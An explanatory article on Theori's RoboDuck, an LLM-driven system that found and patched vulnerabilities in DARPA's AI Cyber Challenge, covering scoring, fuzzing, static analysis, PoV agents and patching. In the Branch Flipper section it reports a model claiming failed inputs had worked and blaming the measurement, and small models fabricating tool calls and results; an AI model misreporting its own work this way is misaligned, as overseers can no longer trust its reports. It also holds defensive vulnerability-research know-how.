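# RoboDuck: how Theori's LLM-centred system finds and patches software vulnerabilities

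## What was RoboDuck built to do, and why did Theori put LLMs first?

RoboDuck is a program that finds security vulnerabilities in open-source software, proves they are real and repairs them without human help. The security firm Theori built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. RoboDuck took third place in the final. Engineers call such a program a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Earlier systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing, but RoboDuck relies mainly on large language models (LLMs) and uses the older techniques to support them.

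Theori audits software for weaknesses, and its staff have competed in capture-the-flag hacking contests for over a decade. RoboDuck is named after Theori's contest team, The Duck.

### The techniques, and one bug

Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) includes a code change to the web server nginx with a small bug that shows how the techniques differ. A function copies an IP address from an incoming web request, character by character, into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) with room for 16 characters, and it never checks whether the buffer is full. A longer address overwrites the memory next to the buffer. This is a buffer overflow, and in bad cases it lets an attacker take control of the server.

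The overflow may have no visible effect at first. The server may keep running with damaged data, or crash much later elsewhere in the code. Testers therefore compile the code with a sanitizer, which adds checks that halt the program at the moment of the bad write. They also need a harness, a small program that passes a block of bytes to the code under test, in this case as a web request.

Fuzzing means running a harness on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer typically alters inputs it already has and keeps the ones that reach new code. It needs no understanding of the program, and every crash it reports really happened. But it would hit the nginx bug only after generating, by chance, a request with an overlong address in the right field, and the stricter the input format, the longer that takes.

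Static analysis examines the source code without running it. An analyser can flag the unchecked write quickly. It can also flag many writes that are safe because an earlier function has already rejected long addresses, so someone has to sort the real bugs from the false alarms.

An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans, calls a tool such as a search for a function's definition, reads the result and continues until the task is done. Given the nginx change, Theori's agent described the overflow and the kind of request that would cause it. It also found the two other vulnerabilities in the same change and raised no false alarms, though Theori picked this example to show the agent working.

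A suspected vulnerability is a bug candidate until someone confirms it with a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that reproducibly triggers the bug through a harness.

### The task in the final

Seven of 42 entrants reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. It had 48 scored challenges from 24 real C and Java projects, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole contest. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organisers wrote most of the 63 known vulnerabilities themselves, modelling them on historical ones, so that an LLM could not just recall them from its training data.

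In the 16 full-mode challenges, the CRS received a complete codebase and could score for a vulnerability anywhere in it. In the 32 delta-mode challenges, it received a codebase and a single change, and only vulnerabilities that the change had introduced or exposed counted. An exposed vulnerability could predate the change, as in the example in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), where a configuration change enables vulnerable code that no input could reach before. In both modes, a vulnerability had to produce a crash through one of the supplied harnesses, and bugs unknown to the organisers counted on the same terms.

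The organisers also sent out 13 SARIF reports, which are static-analysis warnings in a standard format. Five were false, and the CRS had to judge whether each report was valid. Finally, it could submit bundles, which link the PoV, patch and SARIF report for the same vulnerability.

No human could step in once the round opened, because DARPA cut off each team's access to its own cloud machines. The CRS could reach only the contest's server, approved LLM providers and whatever it needed to build and run the code. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLM calls. Submissions made after a team exceeded either limit did not count, but the amount spent was not part of the score (Theori, 2025).

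### How the scoring worked

A PoV earned 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct SARIF assessment 1, with each value falling steadily to half by the deadline. A correct bundle of PoV and patch added half of their combined value, up to 4 points, and linking a SARIF report to both added 3 more, for a maximum of 7. An incorrect bundle lost points. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7, but DARPA's formula sets the SARIF part of an incorrect bundle to zero, which would make the minimum −4.

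A vulnerability that a CRS proved, patched and bundled immediately was therefore worth 12 points without any SARIF report, while the same work submitted at the deadline was worth 6.

DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. The fourth power makes the penalty very gentle at first. The version of the guide that DARPA had published in March 2025 used a square instead, and the difference is large:

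| Share of accurate submissions (r) | Multiplier in the final (fourth power) | Multiplier in the March version (square) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.19 |

A CRS could submit a few doubtful patches at little risk, but the risk grew as wrong ones accumulated. Suppose a CRS has 12 points on a challenge from three accurate submissions: a PoV, a patch and the bundle that joins them. It could also submit a doubtful patch for a second bug, late enough that the patch would earn only 3 points. If the patch is wrong, r falls to three quarters and the CRS loses about 0.05 points, so submitting is worthwhile if the patch has even a 2% chance of being right. After three wrong patches, a fourth would lose the CRS about half a point, so the next patch would need about a one in seven chance of being right.

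A PoV counted as inaccurate if it did not reproduce, and a patch did if it fixed nothing or repeated an earlier fix. Changing a SARIF verdict also counted as an inaccuracy, because DARPA scored only the last verdict and treated earlier ones as errors. Duplicate PoVs did not count as inaccurate, nor did patches that built correctly but failed the project's functional tests.

A patch scored only if it stopped every known PoV for a vulnerability, including those from the organisers and rival teams. But the CRS that wrote the patch did not need a PoV of its own, so it could still earn the 6 points by patching a bug it had recognised but could not trigger. This suited a design in which LLMs read code and flag possible bugs.

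### The semifinal version

The RoboDuck of the 2024 semifinal was a different, much smaller system. Theori had stayed out of the contest's funded track because it thought too little information was available to write a proposal it believed in. It applied to the open track just before the deadline at the end of April 2024, and DARPA accepted the draft in May. According to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), the company spared two employees for the project. They wrote the code between May and July, "hastily" according to Theori's notes to the released version.

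In the semifinal, the system had four hours per project, three moderate machines and $100 of LLM credit. Theori calculated that reading just once through the Linux kernel, one of the challenge projects, would cost about $130 with the cheapest available model. Giving the model only the new changes did not work either, because whether a shortened buffer or a missing length check is dangerous can depend on code elsewhere. So Theori used LLMs to strengthen existing static and dynamic techniques. LLMs also wrote the patches, which was harder than Theori had expected because a model that had to repeat a long file with one small correction often made unintended changes to other lines.

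RoboDuck qualified for the final and won Theori $2 million. Theori reports that RoboDuck came first among all the entries, with the most achievements and the widest range of bug types.

### Why LLMs first

For the final, Theori wrote a new version between August 2024 and June 2025 and reversed its priorities. LLMs would handle every part of the task, with fuzzing and static analysis "available for backup". Theori gives three reasons: this was the most exciting way to build a system, a system built on LLMs improves automatically whenever the models do, and LLM agents had already shown promise on security tasks in 2023, when DARPA announced the contest.

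Of Theori's reasons, only the early promise of agents bears on whether the design would work in 2025. Excitement is a matter of taste, and the hope that the system would later improve without extra work could do little for a contest with a fixed date. Theori was familiar with the alternative, since its staff included members of the team behind Mayhem, which won DARPA's earlier contest for autonomous systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2016.

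The alternative was what Theori calls a "fuzzing-first" design, which runs fuzzers until something crashes and then has an LLM write a patch. Theori grants that this can be the basis of a competitive entry. Each crash is real, but the system misses any bug that its fuzzers cannot reach. Several teams used LLMs to help their fuzzers reach more bugs. Trail of Bits, which finished second, had LLMs write programs that produce starting inputs for its fuzzers. It explains this in *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison of the seven finalists written before the results.

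RoboDuck mostly works the other way round. It starts with a list of suspected bugs, tens of thousands of them in a large project and nearly all wrong, and tries to trigger crashes from the few real ones. This approach is attractive because an LLM can flag a bug that random inputs would hardly ever trigger. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes one that RoboDuck found, a buffer overflow in an extension of the database SQLite. The organisers had not planted it, and SQLite's developers have since fixed it. Theori thinks a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding it without targeting that specific pattern. The drawback is that RoboDuck has to sort the real bugs from the false ones, and if the sorting fails, it wastes money on bugs that do not exist.

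RoboDuck was one of the most LLM-centred entries, but other teams also had LLMs write PoVs directly. Zhang and colleagues found PoV-writing agents in five of the seven systems, and Trail of Bits reports that another finalist, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, produced about 90% of its PoVs by direct LLM reasoning. Theori's further claim that no other team chose this approach is therefore too strong.

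### From source code to submission

When a challenge arrives, RoboDuck looks for bugs in several ways at once. A conventional static analyser (for C code) and LLMs examine the source, while fuzzers run in the background. In delta-mode, agents read the code change. These methods all produce bug candidates, which Zhang and colleagues describe as central to the entire system.

Candidates from static analysis then go through two filters. A very cheap LLM query scores each one for plausibility, and an agent investigates the highest-scoring ones at much greater cost. A fuzzer's crash skips these filters because it is already known to be real. RoboDuck groups it with similar crashes, and an agent writes a description of the underlying bug.

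For each candidate bug that survives the filters, one set of agents tries to write an input that triggers it, while another agent starts on a patch without waiting to see whether they succeed. This wastes some patching effort, but Theori was right to spend money on speed because the available points fell by the hour and unspent money was worth nothing.

The two lines of work rejoin at verification, where RoboDuck runs each new PoV to check that the program crashes. It then runs the PoV against the patched program to check that the crash is gone. If the program still crashes, RoboDuck starts patching again with the failed case as an extra test. It sends whatever passes to the contest's server, with bundles that link related submissions. SARIF reports are part of the same process because RoboDuck judges them largely by comparing them with the candidates it already has.

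### What runs it all

Theori says that much of the work of building a CRS went into supporting code, and that the main failures it had to fix in testing came from that code rather than from the LLM-first approach.

A single Python process coordinates everything. It is asynchronous, meaning that it works on other jobs while one waits for an answer from an LLM provider or another machine, so it can manage thousands of concurrent workers. A scheduler rations scarce resources, mainly LLM calls and Docker containers (isolated environments that contain a program and everything it needs to run).

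Nearly every stage except the LLMs' reading of source code requires a working build of the project. RoboDuck needs one build with debugging information, one that records which code an input reaches, one for the static analyser, one for each sanitizer and one for each attempted patch. Building an unfamiliar project automatically is generally hard, but it was feasible here because the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a public collection of open-source projects already packaged for fuzzing. RoboDuck makes some builds in advance to save time and others only on demand to save resources, and keeps them for reuse.

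Builds and fuzzing would exhaust the machine that runs the coordinating process, so RoboDuck sends them to remote hosts running Docker. In Theori's released code, one setting controls how many hosts only fuzz, and another controls how many handle all other jobs. Both numbers stay fixed for the whole run.

Theori chose a fixed set of hosts over the usual alternative, dynamic scaling, in which software such as Kubernetes adds and removes capacity as demand changes. A fixed set has a predictable cost, which mattered because overspending voided later submissions. Jobs also wait less for machines to start, and less can go wrong. Reliability was important because the AIxCC rules did not allow an engineer to step in if the scaling software failed, as one would at an ordinary company. Some fixed hosts sit idle in quiet periods, but this did not lower a team's score. Using remote hosts also meant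 moving a lot of data, which the version in the final did by packing files into archives and sending them over the network.

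## How does RoboDuck find bugs and decide which are real?

RoboDuck gets its bug candidates from a conventional static analyser, LLMs and fuzzers. To decide which are real, it spends about a tenth of a cent checking each static-analysis report, then about 50 cents on each of the most promising ones.

### Infer

The conventional analyser is Infer, an open-source tool from Meta. It works out what values a variable could hold and follows them across functions, looking for problems such as null pointers, overflows and reads or writes outside a buffer. Theori chose it because it supports several languages and doesn't need rules written for each project.

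Infer generally reports an operation when it cannot prove the operation is safe, which is much weaker than having evidence of a bug. Theori gives an example from FreeRDP, an open-source implementation of the Remote Desktop Protocol. Infer warned that a subtraction in code that reads a client's monitor settings could cause an integer overflow. It gave the range of both numbers as minus infinity to plus infinity, meaning it had found no limits on either. The bug was real, and FreeRDP's developers have since fixed it. But Infer could have given the same warning about a harmless subtraction if it had failed to follow an earlier check on the numbers.

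In Theori's workflow, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false. Infer also missed real bugs, partly because of errors in its own code, and Theori fixed some of those errors in the overflow checks. Infer has to hook into a project's compilation to analyse the code. This was simple enough for C, but Theori never got Infer support into the submitted system for Java, where LLMs did all the static analysis.

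### LLMs that read the source

To search a whole codebase, RoboDuck sends pieces of code to an LLM and asks it to find bugs. Each query is single-shot, meaning one prompt and one answer, with no tools. An agent could look up how other code uses a function, but it makes many calls to the model for each question. RoboDuck's later investigations cost 50 cents each. At that price per function, reading a project with 10,000 functions once would cost $5,000, while the contest's LLM budget averaged about $1,000 per challenge.

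RoboDuck divides the code in two ways. In single-function mode, it gives the LLM one function and little else, so the LLM can detect an unchecked write but often cannot determine whether the caller has already checked the length. In large-chunk mode, RoboDuck gives the LLM several complete files that are probably related, so that the LLM can follow a value from one function to another. RoboDuck uses two different LLMs in each mode.

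These readings can catch bugs that have no standard pattern. For a practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP that copies data from the network into executable memory and runs it. They disguised it with meaningless names and junk comments, and wrote in their notes that it should be hard for a CRS to understand. An LLM labelled it a backdoor and correctly explained what it did. Theori reports that LLM analysis found several bugs that traditional techniques had missed, but its false-positive rate was high and varied with the model and mode.

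### Agents that read code changes

Delta-mode challenges gave the LLMs much less to read. According to Zhang and colleagues, the changes that contained planted vulnerabilities ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. Using agents is practical at that size, and RoboDuck runs two in parallel. One receives a pruned version of the change, without the files that the compiler does not use in this build. The other receives the complete change, in case the pruning removes too much. Pruning matters more for the changes without planted bugs, which ranged from 3,200 lines to over a million.

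For each suspected bug, an agent must name the function and file, describe the cause and state the conditions for triggering it, including how data travels from the harness to the bug and what the input must contain. Later agents use these conditions, but Theori asks for them mainly to make the reporting agent consider whether any input can trigger the bug. The reporting agents raise far fewer false alarms than the searches of complete codebases.

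### Fuzzing and Branch Flipper

Theori kept the fuzzing simple. RoboDuck runs libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer, with the harnesses the projects already provide. Zhang and colleagues list four other finalists that added more fuzzing engines for C.

A fuzzer does better if it starts from good sample inputs, called seeds. Before the contest, Theori downloaded collections of seeds from GitHub and ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing infrastructure. Many projects read the same formats, so seeds made for one project can help with another. RoboDuck matches seeds to harnesses by checking which code they reach. It also gives the fuzzers any inputs that its agents write while attempting PoVs.

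Even with good seeds, a fuzzer tends to get stuck at conditions that random changes rarely satisfy, such as a check for a particular identifier deep inside a message. Theori fuzzed FreeRDP on many cores for many hours without finding the overflow that Infer had flagged, and only inputs written by an LLM reached that part of the program.

RoboDuck therefore has an LLM agent, Branch Flipper, that writes inputs to get past such conditions. *Branch Flipper*, a technical report by Kim at Theori, explains how the agent chooses its targets. A static analysis tool called Joern first maps which functions call which. Branch Flipper then looks for functions that the fuzzers have reached but that contain a call to one they have not. More than 10,000 of these can appear per hour early in a run, far too many for an agent. Random mutation solves some of them, so Branch Flipper waits before it acts. It then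 finds the condition immediately around the missing call and asks an LLM, in a single query, whether any input could satisfy it. Sometimes none can, because the harness fixes a setting. Branch Flipper first tries the conditions with the most unexplored code behind them.

The agent starts from an input that already reaches the right function, so it can focus on the one remaining condition. LLMs have trouble interpreting raw bytes, so a decoder first turns the input into labelled fields. An LLM wrote this decoder earlier, after studying the harness. The agent reads the condition, works out which fields to change and writes a Python script that produces a new input.

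RoboDuck runs the input and checks whether the program took the new path. If it didn't, RoboDuck shows the agent which of the executed lines were closest to the target, and the agent tries again. Kim found that after repeated failures, the model sometimes generated responses insisting that its input had worked and that the measurement was faulty. The system then requires at least one more attempt, however confident the response is.

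Kim tested Branch Flipper with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 26 of 47 conditions that were known to be solvable (55%), ranging from 3 of 11 on nginx to 7 of 10 on the Java web server Tomcat. A 24-hour run on 12 projects was a harder test because it started from OSS-Fuzz's public seeds, which already covered much of the code. In that run, 21 of Branch Flipper's 116 attempts succeeded (18.1%).

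In 10 other cases, the LLM reported success but the coverage check did not confirm it. Kim notes that the check was sometimes wrong, because line numbers could differ between Joern and the fuzzers' coverage data, and includes these cases in an upper estimate of 26.7%. The lower figure is safer because the model tends to report success when it has failed.

Branch Flipper's 18% success rate is useful because each success opens new code to the fuzzers. But it made only 116 attempts in a day, while thousands of blocked calls can appear in an hour, so it can only supplement random mutation. Most successes took no more than three tries, and agents that continued past ten turns often repeated earlier failures, so stopping them sooner would probably have saved money.

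Branch Flipper helped more directly when Theori gave it to the agents that write PoVs. In a test on 18 known vulnerabilities, the agents triggered 15 with it and 12 without it, and the LLM cost fell from $17 to $11. With it, they also failed to trigger one bug that they had triggered without it, so some of the gain may be luck.

### Turning crashes into bug reports

When a fuzzer triggers a crash, it produces the input and a stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when the program halted) without identifying the cause. One bug can also produce many crashes. Lacrosse, another finalist, generated over 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability.

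RoboDuck first groups crashes by a fingerprint of their stack traces. It then groups them by any patches it has already written, since two crashes probably have the same cause if the same patch stops both. Finally, an LLM agent writes a description of the bug and tries to match it with the vulnerabilities already on record. The agent doesn't have to examine every crash because the mechanical comparisons come first.

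Grouping can also merge separate bugs. In the final, the proxy program shadowsocks-libev had five distinct overflows in one large function, and only the line numbers distinguished them. Zhang and colleagues found that coarse grouping failed to separate them. A CRS that makes this mistake submits one PoV when it could have scored for five.

### The two filters

For each candidate from static analysis, RoboDuck first asks an LLM whether the report is "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. It then uses the probability that the model assigns to each of the two words, rather than the answer itself. If two reports are both judged "likely", one with a probability of 55% and the other with 98%, RoboDuck can investigate the second one first.

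The same prompt can give slightly different probabilities each time, which Theori attributes to the way some LLMs schedule their internal computation. RoboDuck therefore averages several samples into a score from 0 to 1. If the probability of "likely" is 0.78, 0.84 and 0.81 in three samples, the report's score is 0.81. Scoring costs about $0.001 per report.

An agent then investigates the top 20%, or as many as the task's budget cap allows, at about $0.50 each. Its tools show the definition of a function, list every place that mentions a name, or display about 50 lines around a given point. Theori preferred these to a general command line, where one careless search can return too much text for an agent to handle. Searching the Linux source for "main", for example, returns 9 megabytes.

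The agent decides whether the report is valid and, if so, adds detail. The FreeRDP backdoor received the maximum score, and an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini then traced the path from the harness to the hidden code. The scoring cost $0.004 and the tracing about $0.80, both somewhat more than average. The agent's report listed what an input must contain to reach the backdoor, which the PoV-writing agents need next. Theori calls this step crucial for the SQLite overflow that RoboDuck found in a practice round, because the bug was easy to trigger once the agent had filled out the report.

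Suppose a project produces 20,000 reports. At Theori's average prices, the costs are:

| Step | Reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score every report | 20,000 | $20 |
| Investigate the top 20% | 4,000 | $2,000 |
| Investigate every report instead | 20,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose also that 20 of the reports are real, in line with Infer's rate, and that 18 of them score in the top 20%. RoboDuck then spends $2,020 to find 18 real bugs, or about $112 each. Investigating the other 16,000 reports would cost $8,000 and find two more, for $4,000 each. Even then, only about one in 220 of the reports that reach the agent is real. The score is therefore useful for ranking reports, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the bug exists.

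In the contest, even $2,000 would have been about twice the average LLM budget for a challenge, and the same budget had to pay for PoVs and patches. On a project this large, the cap could therefore stop the investigations well before they reached 20%.

The cut-off can discard real bugs. The scoring model cannot look anything up, so it is likely to give too low a score to a bug whose danger depends on code elsewhere, or to a terse report such as Infer's warning about FreeRDP. Because the cut-off is relative, a real bug with a fairly high score can still miss the top 20% if the project produces many plausible false alarms. The agent can also wrongly reject a real bug that passes the cut-off.

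RoboDuck may find a discarded bug again if another LLM describes it more clearly or a fuzzer hits it. It has fewer chances to recover bugs that fuzzers struggle to reach.

### Judging SARIF reports

RoboDuck declares a SARIF report valid if the report matches one of its candidates. Otherwise, it declares the report invalid, but changes the verdict if supporting evidence turns up later.

This takes little extra work because RoboDuck has already searched for bugs. But it depends on good filtering, since a match with one of Infer's false alarms would mean very little. It also treats RoboDuck's failure to find a bug as evidence that no bug exists. That evidence is weak early in a challenge, and changing a verdict hurt a team's accuracy.

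Two other teams, Trail of Bits and the contest winner, Team Atlanta, declared a report valid only when they had a matching PoV and otherwise submitted nothing, so they could not score on the five false reports. A third team, 42-b3yond-6ug, mainly asked an LLM to judge each report directly. The team got 10 of the 13 right and earned 9.7 points, the most of any finalist on this task.

RoboDuck earned 4.9 points. Each correct verdict was worth at most one point, so it must have got at least five right. Zhang and colleagues give its accuracy as 62.5%, which would fit five out of eight, although they count only seven submissions. RoboDuck stopped working partway through the final, so the comparison doesn't reflect methods alone.

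### What LLMs did and what older tools did

| Stage | LLMs | Older tools |
|---|---|---|
| Search a full codebase | Read single functions and groups of files | Infer analyses C code |
| Search a code change | Two agents look for new bugs | Compilation data shows which files to prune |
| Fuzz | Branch Flipper writes inputs for blocked paths | libFuzzer generates and runs inputs; Joern maps function calls |
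| Sort crashes | An agent describes each bug and looks for duplicates | Sanitizers expose errors; stack fingerprints group crashes |
| Filter candidates | A model scores reports; an agent investigates the best | A code index supplies definitions and references |
| Trigger a bug | Agents write the input | A debugger shows what happened; a sanitizer confirms the crash |
| Patch a bug | Agents write the fix | The compiler, the project's tests and PoVs check it |

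RoboDuck's LLM agents searched the code for bugs themselves, as well as sifting the thousands of candidates that Infer generated. Trail of Bits mentioned only the sifting when it described the design, before Theori released RoboDuck's code. The older tools also mattered more than Theori suggests when it calls fuzzing and static analysis a backup. RoboDuck could find bugs without Infer, as it did in Java, but its agents needed an index to navigate a large codebase efficiently.

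The older tools also provide the only firm evidence that a bug is real, by showing that an input makes the program crash. When an LLM reports a bug after reading code, another LLM query scores the report and an agent investigates it, but all three may make the same mistake.

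## How does RoboDuck trigger a bug and write a patch?

When a bug candidate passes RoboDuck's filters, three LLM agents called PoV producers try to trigger the bug while another agent works on a patch.

### The input encoder

A harness accepts any block of bytes, but the program it tests usually rejects bytes in the wrong format. A login message might need the length of the username, then the username, then the length of the password, then the password. If a length is wrong, the program discards the message before reaching the buggy code.

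RoboDuck therefore has an agent study the harness and write an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful parameters into the bytes the harness expects. The agent chooses the parameters. In an example from Theori, they are a username and a password, so a producer can try a very long username without working out where each byte goes. When a harness has no useful structure of this kind, the encoder's only parameter is a block of text or bytes.

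The agent tests the encoder before any producer relies on it. It can pass in a recognisable username, pause the program in a debugger and check that the right variable contains it. RoboDuck then stores the encoder and gives it to every producer that targets the same harness. When an input fails, the producer can concentrate on the bug instead of debugging the format as well, but any error in the encoder that the test misses will affect all of those producers.

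### The producer and its helpers

The producer can fetch an encoder, run an input and question two helper agents. One answers questions about the source code, and the other runs the program in a debugger to find out why an input failed. The producer cannot open the source code or the debugger itself.

This restriction limits how much text the producer, the agent that needs to understand the bug best, has to read. Everything an agent reads stays in its context, the text that the model processes at every step, and models use a long context less reliably than a short one. Finding out where a program checks a length might take a dozen searches and several pages of code. The source helper does this work in its own context and returns only the answer, which Theori calls a form of "context compression". The helper also works better because its instructions cover a single narrow task.

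Theori compares an agent's task to a maze in which most paths are dead ends, and found that agents solve several small mazes more reliably than one large one. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of making an irrecoverable mistake at each step would complete a 40-step task about 13% of the time. Dividing the task into four ten-step parts would not change this by itself, but if the system could check each part and retry it once after a failure, the success rate would rise to about 50%. Theori acknowledges that dividing a task can rule out some shortcuts.

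In theory, most of the agents could have worked with just two tools, one for writing files and one for running commands. But a command could produce too much output, run for too long or break the agent's loop. Printing a whole file to read one definition filled the context with irrelevant code. Finding every caller of a function usually took several commands, and the model could make a mistake at each one.

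The source helper therefore uses the same kind of narrow search tools as the agents that filter candidates. These tools also help the agent recover from bad queries. If a name has several definitions, the error message includes enough information to choose one. If a search finds too many results, the agent gets a message to narrow it. If the code index has no match, the tool searches the plain text instead. Theori spent more time choosing tools than on any other part of building its agents.

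If a producer fails several times, RoboDuck prompts it to propose three explanations for the failure and test each one with the debugging helper. Theori used these interventions sparingly, because progress is hard to measure and a new instruction can disrupt an agent that is close to succeeding.

Other problems depended on the model. Some models, such as o4-mini, occasionally kept working when they already had enough information, so RoboDuck tells them to finish once their context reaches a certain length. Small models sometimes made up a tool call and its result. To prevent this, Theori used a setting for about a third of its agents that forces the model to make a real tool call at every step, and gave those agents a tool for ending the task.

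### Three producers in a race

The three producers for each candidate run on different models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4, and OpenAI's o3. When one writes an input that crashes the program, RoboDuck stops the other two. Theori pays for up to three attempts in order to finish sooner. Using different models probably also raises the chance of success, because one may trigger a bug that another can't.

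RoboDuck's supporting code detects crashes itself instead of relying on a producer agent to report success. When a producer triggered the FreeRDP backdoor, the harness printed about 60 kilobytes of text, which was too much to add to the agent's context. The producer received only an error message advising it to try another approach. But the supporting code had detected the crash, so it saved the input and stopped the agent.

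Failed inputs are useful too. Theori saw cases in which a fuzzer altered one of them and crashed the program before the producer did.

### The FreeRDP overflow

Theori has published logs of its agents, including one that covers the integer overflow in FreeRDP that Infer flagged and long fuzzing runs missed. Theori selected these examples from over 100 gigabytes of logs, so they are better evidence of how the system works than of how often it succeeds.

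The producer began with Infer's terse warning. It had the source helper explain the bug and identify which of FreeRDP's harnesses could reach it. It then requested an encoder for that harness, but the encoder was so basic that the producer had to build most of the message itself. This was difficult because the message, a request to open a remote desktop connection, has several layers, each with its own format.

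The producer looked for an existing test message to modify but did not get one. Several of its questions to the source helper also went unanswered because the helper ran out of allowed turns. The producer usually retried with a simpler or more specific question. Theori later changed the helper's instructions to reduce these failures.

The producer then tried a minimal message and asked the debugging helper whether it had reached the vulnerable function. The helper found that FreeRDP had rejected the message at an earlier check because a protocol identifier was incorrectly encoded, and explained how to fix this. The agents could not search the internet, so they relied on the code and what they had learned about the protocol in training. After about 40 minutes and $4.25 of LLM calls, the producer triggered the overflow.

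The model could not have remembered the bug from the developers' fix, which they made after its training data ended. But Theori reports that RoboDuck spotted this bug in several test runs and "rarely successfully triggered it". The $4.25 covers only one successful attempt. If one attempt in ten succeeded and every attempt cost the same, each PoV would cost $42.50.

The failed helper calls also show why these systems are hard to evaluate. The producer worked around a faulty helper, so Theori had to read the logs to find the fault, which a count of successes would not have revealed.

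For Tika, a Java program that extracts text and metadata from files, Theori published every PoV log from one test run. These logs give a better idea of how much work is wasted. They include attempts to trigger reported bugs that weren't real, and others that may have been impossible because of how the program was built. Theori says the attempts for each project cost hundreds of dollars in total.

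In one Tika attempt, the bug report said that a crafted zip file could make the program access files outside its intended folder, but the code that handled zip files blocked every try. The producer then switched to another harness and another archive format, tar, and unexpectedly succeeded on the first try. Python's standard library can create both formats, so the producer did not have to assemble the archives byte by byte as a fuzzer would.

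### Was RoboDuck the only system to do this?

Theori says that no other team had LLMs write PoVs directly, and that only RoboDuck had a complete pipeline for producing PoVs without fuzzing or similar techniques. The system built by another team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, contradicts both claims.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's method. For a code change, the system gives an LLM the change and the harness's source code, and asks for a Python script that creates a triggering input. It runs the script and tests the input. If nothing crashes, it shows the LLM the program's output and which code ran, then asks for another attempt. After five failures, it switches to a different model. For a complete codebase, LLMs first take the functions that a harness can reach and rank them by how likely they are to be vulnerable. In the three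 unscored rounds before the final, these methods found nearly all of the team's PoVs, and libFuzzer found only one or two.

Trail of Bits, Team Atlanta and Shellphish are also among the five finalists in which Zhang and colleagues found PoV-writing agents. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and Park, 2025), the report on Team Atlanta's system, lists a "Blob Generation Agent"; a blob is the block of bytes that a harness receives. Theori may not have had a chance to study the other systems before it published its claims on 8 August 2025. A day earlier, Trail of Bits wrote that it had not seen its rivals' code.

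RoboDuck still stands out for how much it leaves to the agent. Its producer chooses what information to look for and which helper to call, whereas in the rival system that Sheng and colleagues describe, a fixed script determines what code and feedback the LLM receives. RoboDuck is also the only one of the five systems that gives its PoV agents no special guidance for each class of weakness, such as buffer overflows or path traversal. Zhang and colleagues call its architecture the most agentic in the final.

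In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) name "LLM-first PoV generation" as RoboDuck's distinctive technique, which fairly describes its emphasis. They also point out that AIxCC scored complete systems and could not credit individual techniques. The results therefore cannot show whether Theori's producer and helpers work better than a simpler script.

### Writing and testing a patch

RoboDuck's patching agent works much like an ordinary coding agent, and Theori wrote most of it in mid-2024. It uses the source helper to read the code. If PoVs are available, a separate step uses up to three of them to work out the bug's root cause.

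The agent writes its edits as a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, with some unchanged lines to show where the changes belong. It therefore doesn't have to repeat a long file to make one correction, as the semifinal version did. LLMs are trained on many diffs but often get details such as line numbers wrong. RoboDuck compensates with sequence alignment, which finds the part of the file that best matches the quoted lines, even if some of the text differs.

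Approximate matching fails when several places in a file look alike. In Theori's log for nginx, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a patch because the same code appeared more than once. It read more of the surrounding code and tried a more complicated patch, which also failed. It then succeeded by splitting the change into four patches.

RoboDuck builds the patched program, then runs the project's own tests and every known PoV for the bug. Most finalists saved time by using only some of the PoVs while developing a patch, then tested against more before submission. RoboDuck uses all of them at both stages.

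RoboDuck can write a patch before it has a PoV. If a later PoV shows that the patch is incomplete, RoboDuck may patch the bug again, as it did with the SQLite overflow. For a second SQLite bug, the early patch passed and RoboDuck kept it.

Tests like these can still miss a bad patch. Zhang and colleagues had two other patching agents try to repair the vulnerabilities from the final, then asked experts to review the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches by Anthropic's Claude Code and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent. Some patches limited the number of repetitions instead of fixing the cause of an infinite loop. Others blocked only one way of triggering a bug, or changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests did not cover. RoboDuck relies on the same kinds of checks, though it was not part of this experiment.

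### Submitting patches without a PoV

RoboDuck also submits patches for bugs it has not triggered, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes, and only if its patches for bugs with PoVs have a record of success. The wait gives the producers time to find an input that tests the patch. The record matters because, if RoboDuck's tested patches are failing, its untested ones are unlikely to do better.

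Trail of Bits reported, based on an interview with the team, that Theori allowed up to two such patches for each confirmed patch with a PoV. The accuracy multiplier makes that a reasonable bet. If RoboDuck has a correct PoV, patch and bundle on a challenge, together worth 12 points, and then submits two untested patches that are both wrong, three of its five submissions are accurate. The multiplier is then 0.974, and the loss is about 0.3 points. A correct patch would add at least 3 points, so the pair is worth submitting if there is about a 10% chance that one of them is right.

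This calculation assumes that the limit applies within each challenge, because DARPA calculated accuracy separately for each one. If successes on one challenge let RoboDuck submit untested patches on another, many wrong patches could accumulate on the second challenge and lead to a much larger penalty.

The finalists took different views of the risk. Team Atlanta could write patches without PoVs but disabled the feature before the final. The table gives each team's policy and two further safeguards, based on Zhang and colleagues' study of the code:

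| Team | Submits patches without a PoV? | Computes a minimal patch set? | Fuzzes the patched program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | After at least 45 minutes, given earlier success | No | No |
| Team Atlanta | No | Yes | No |
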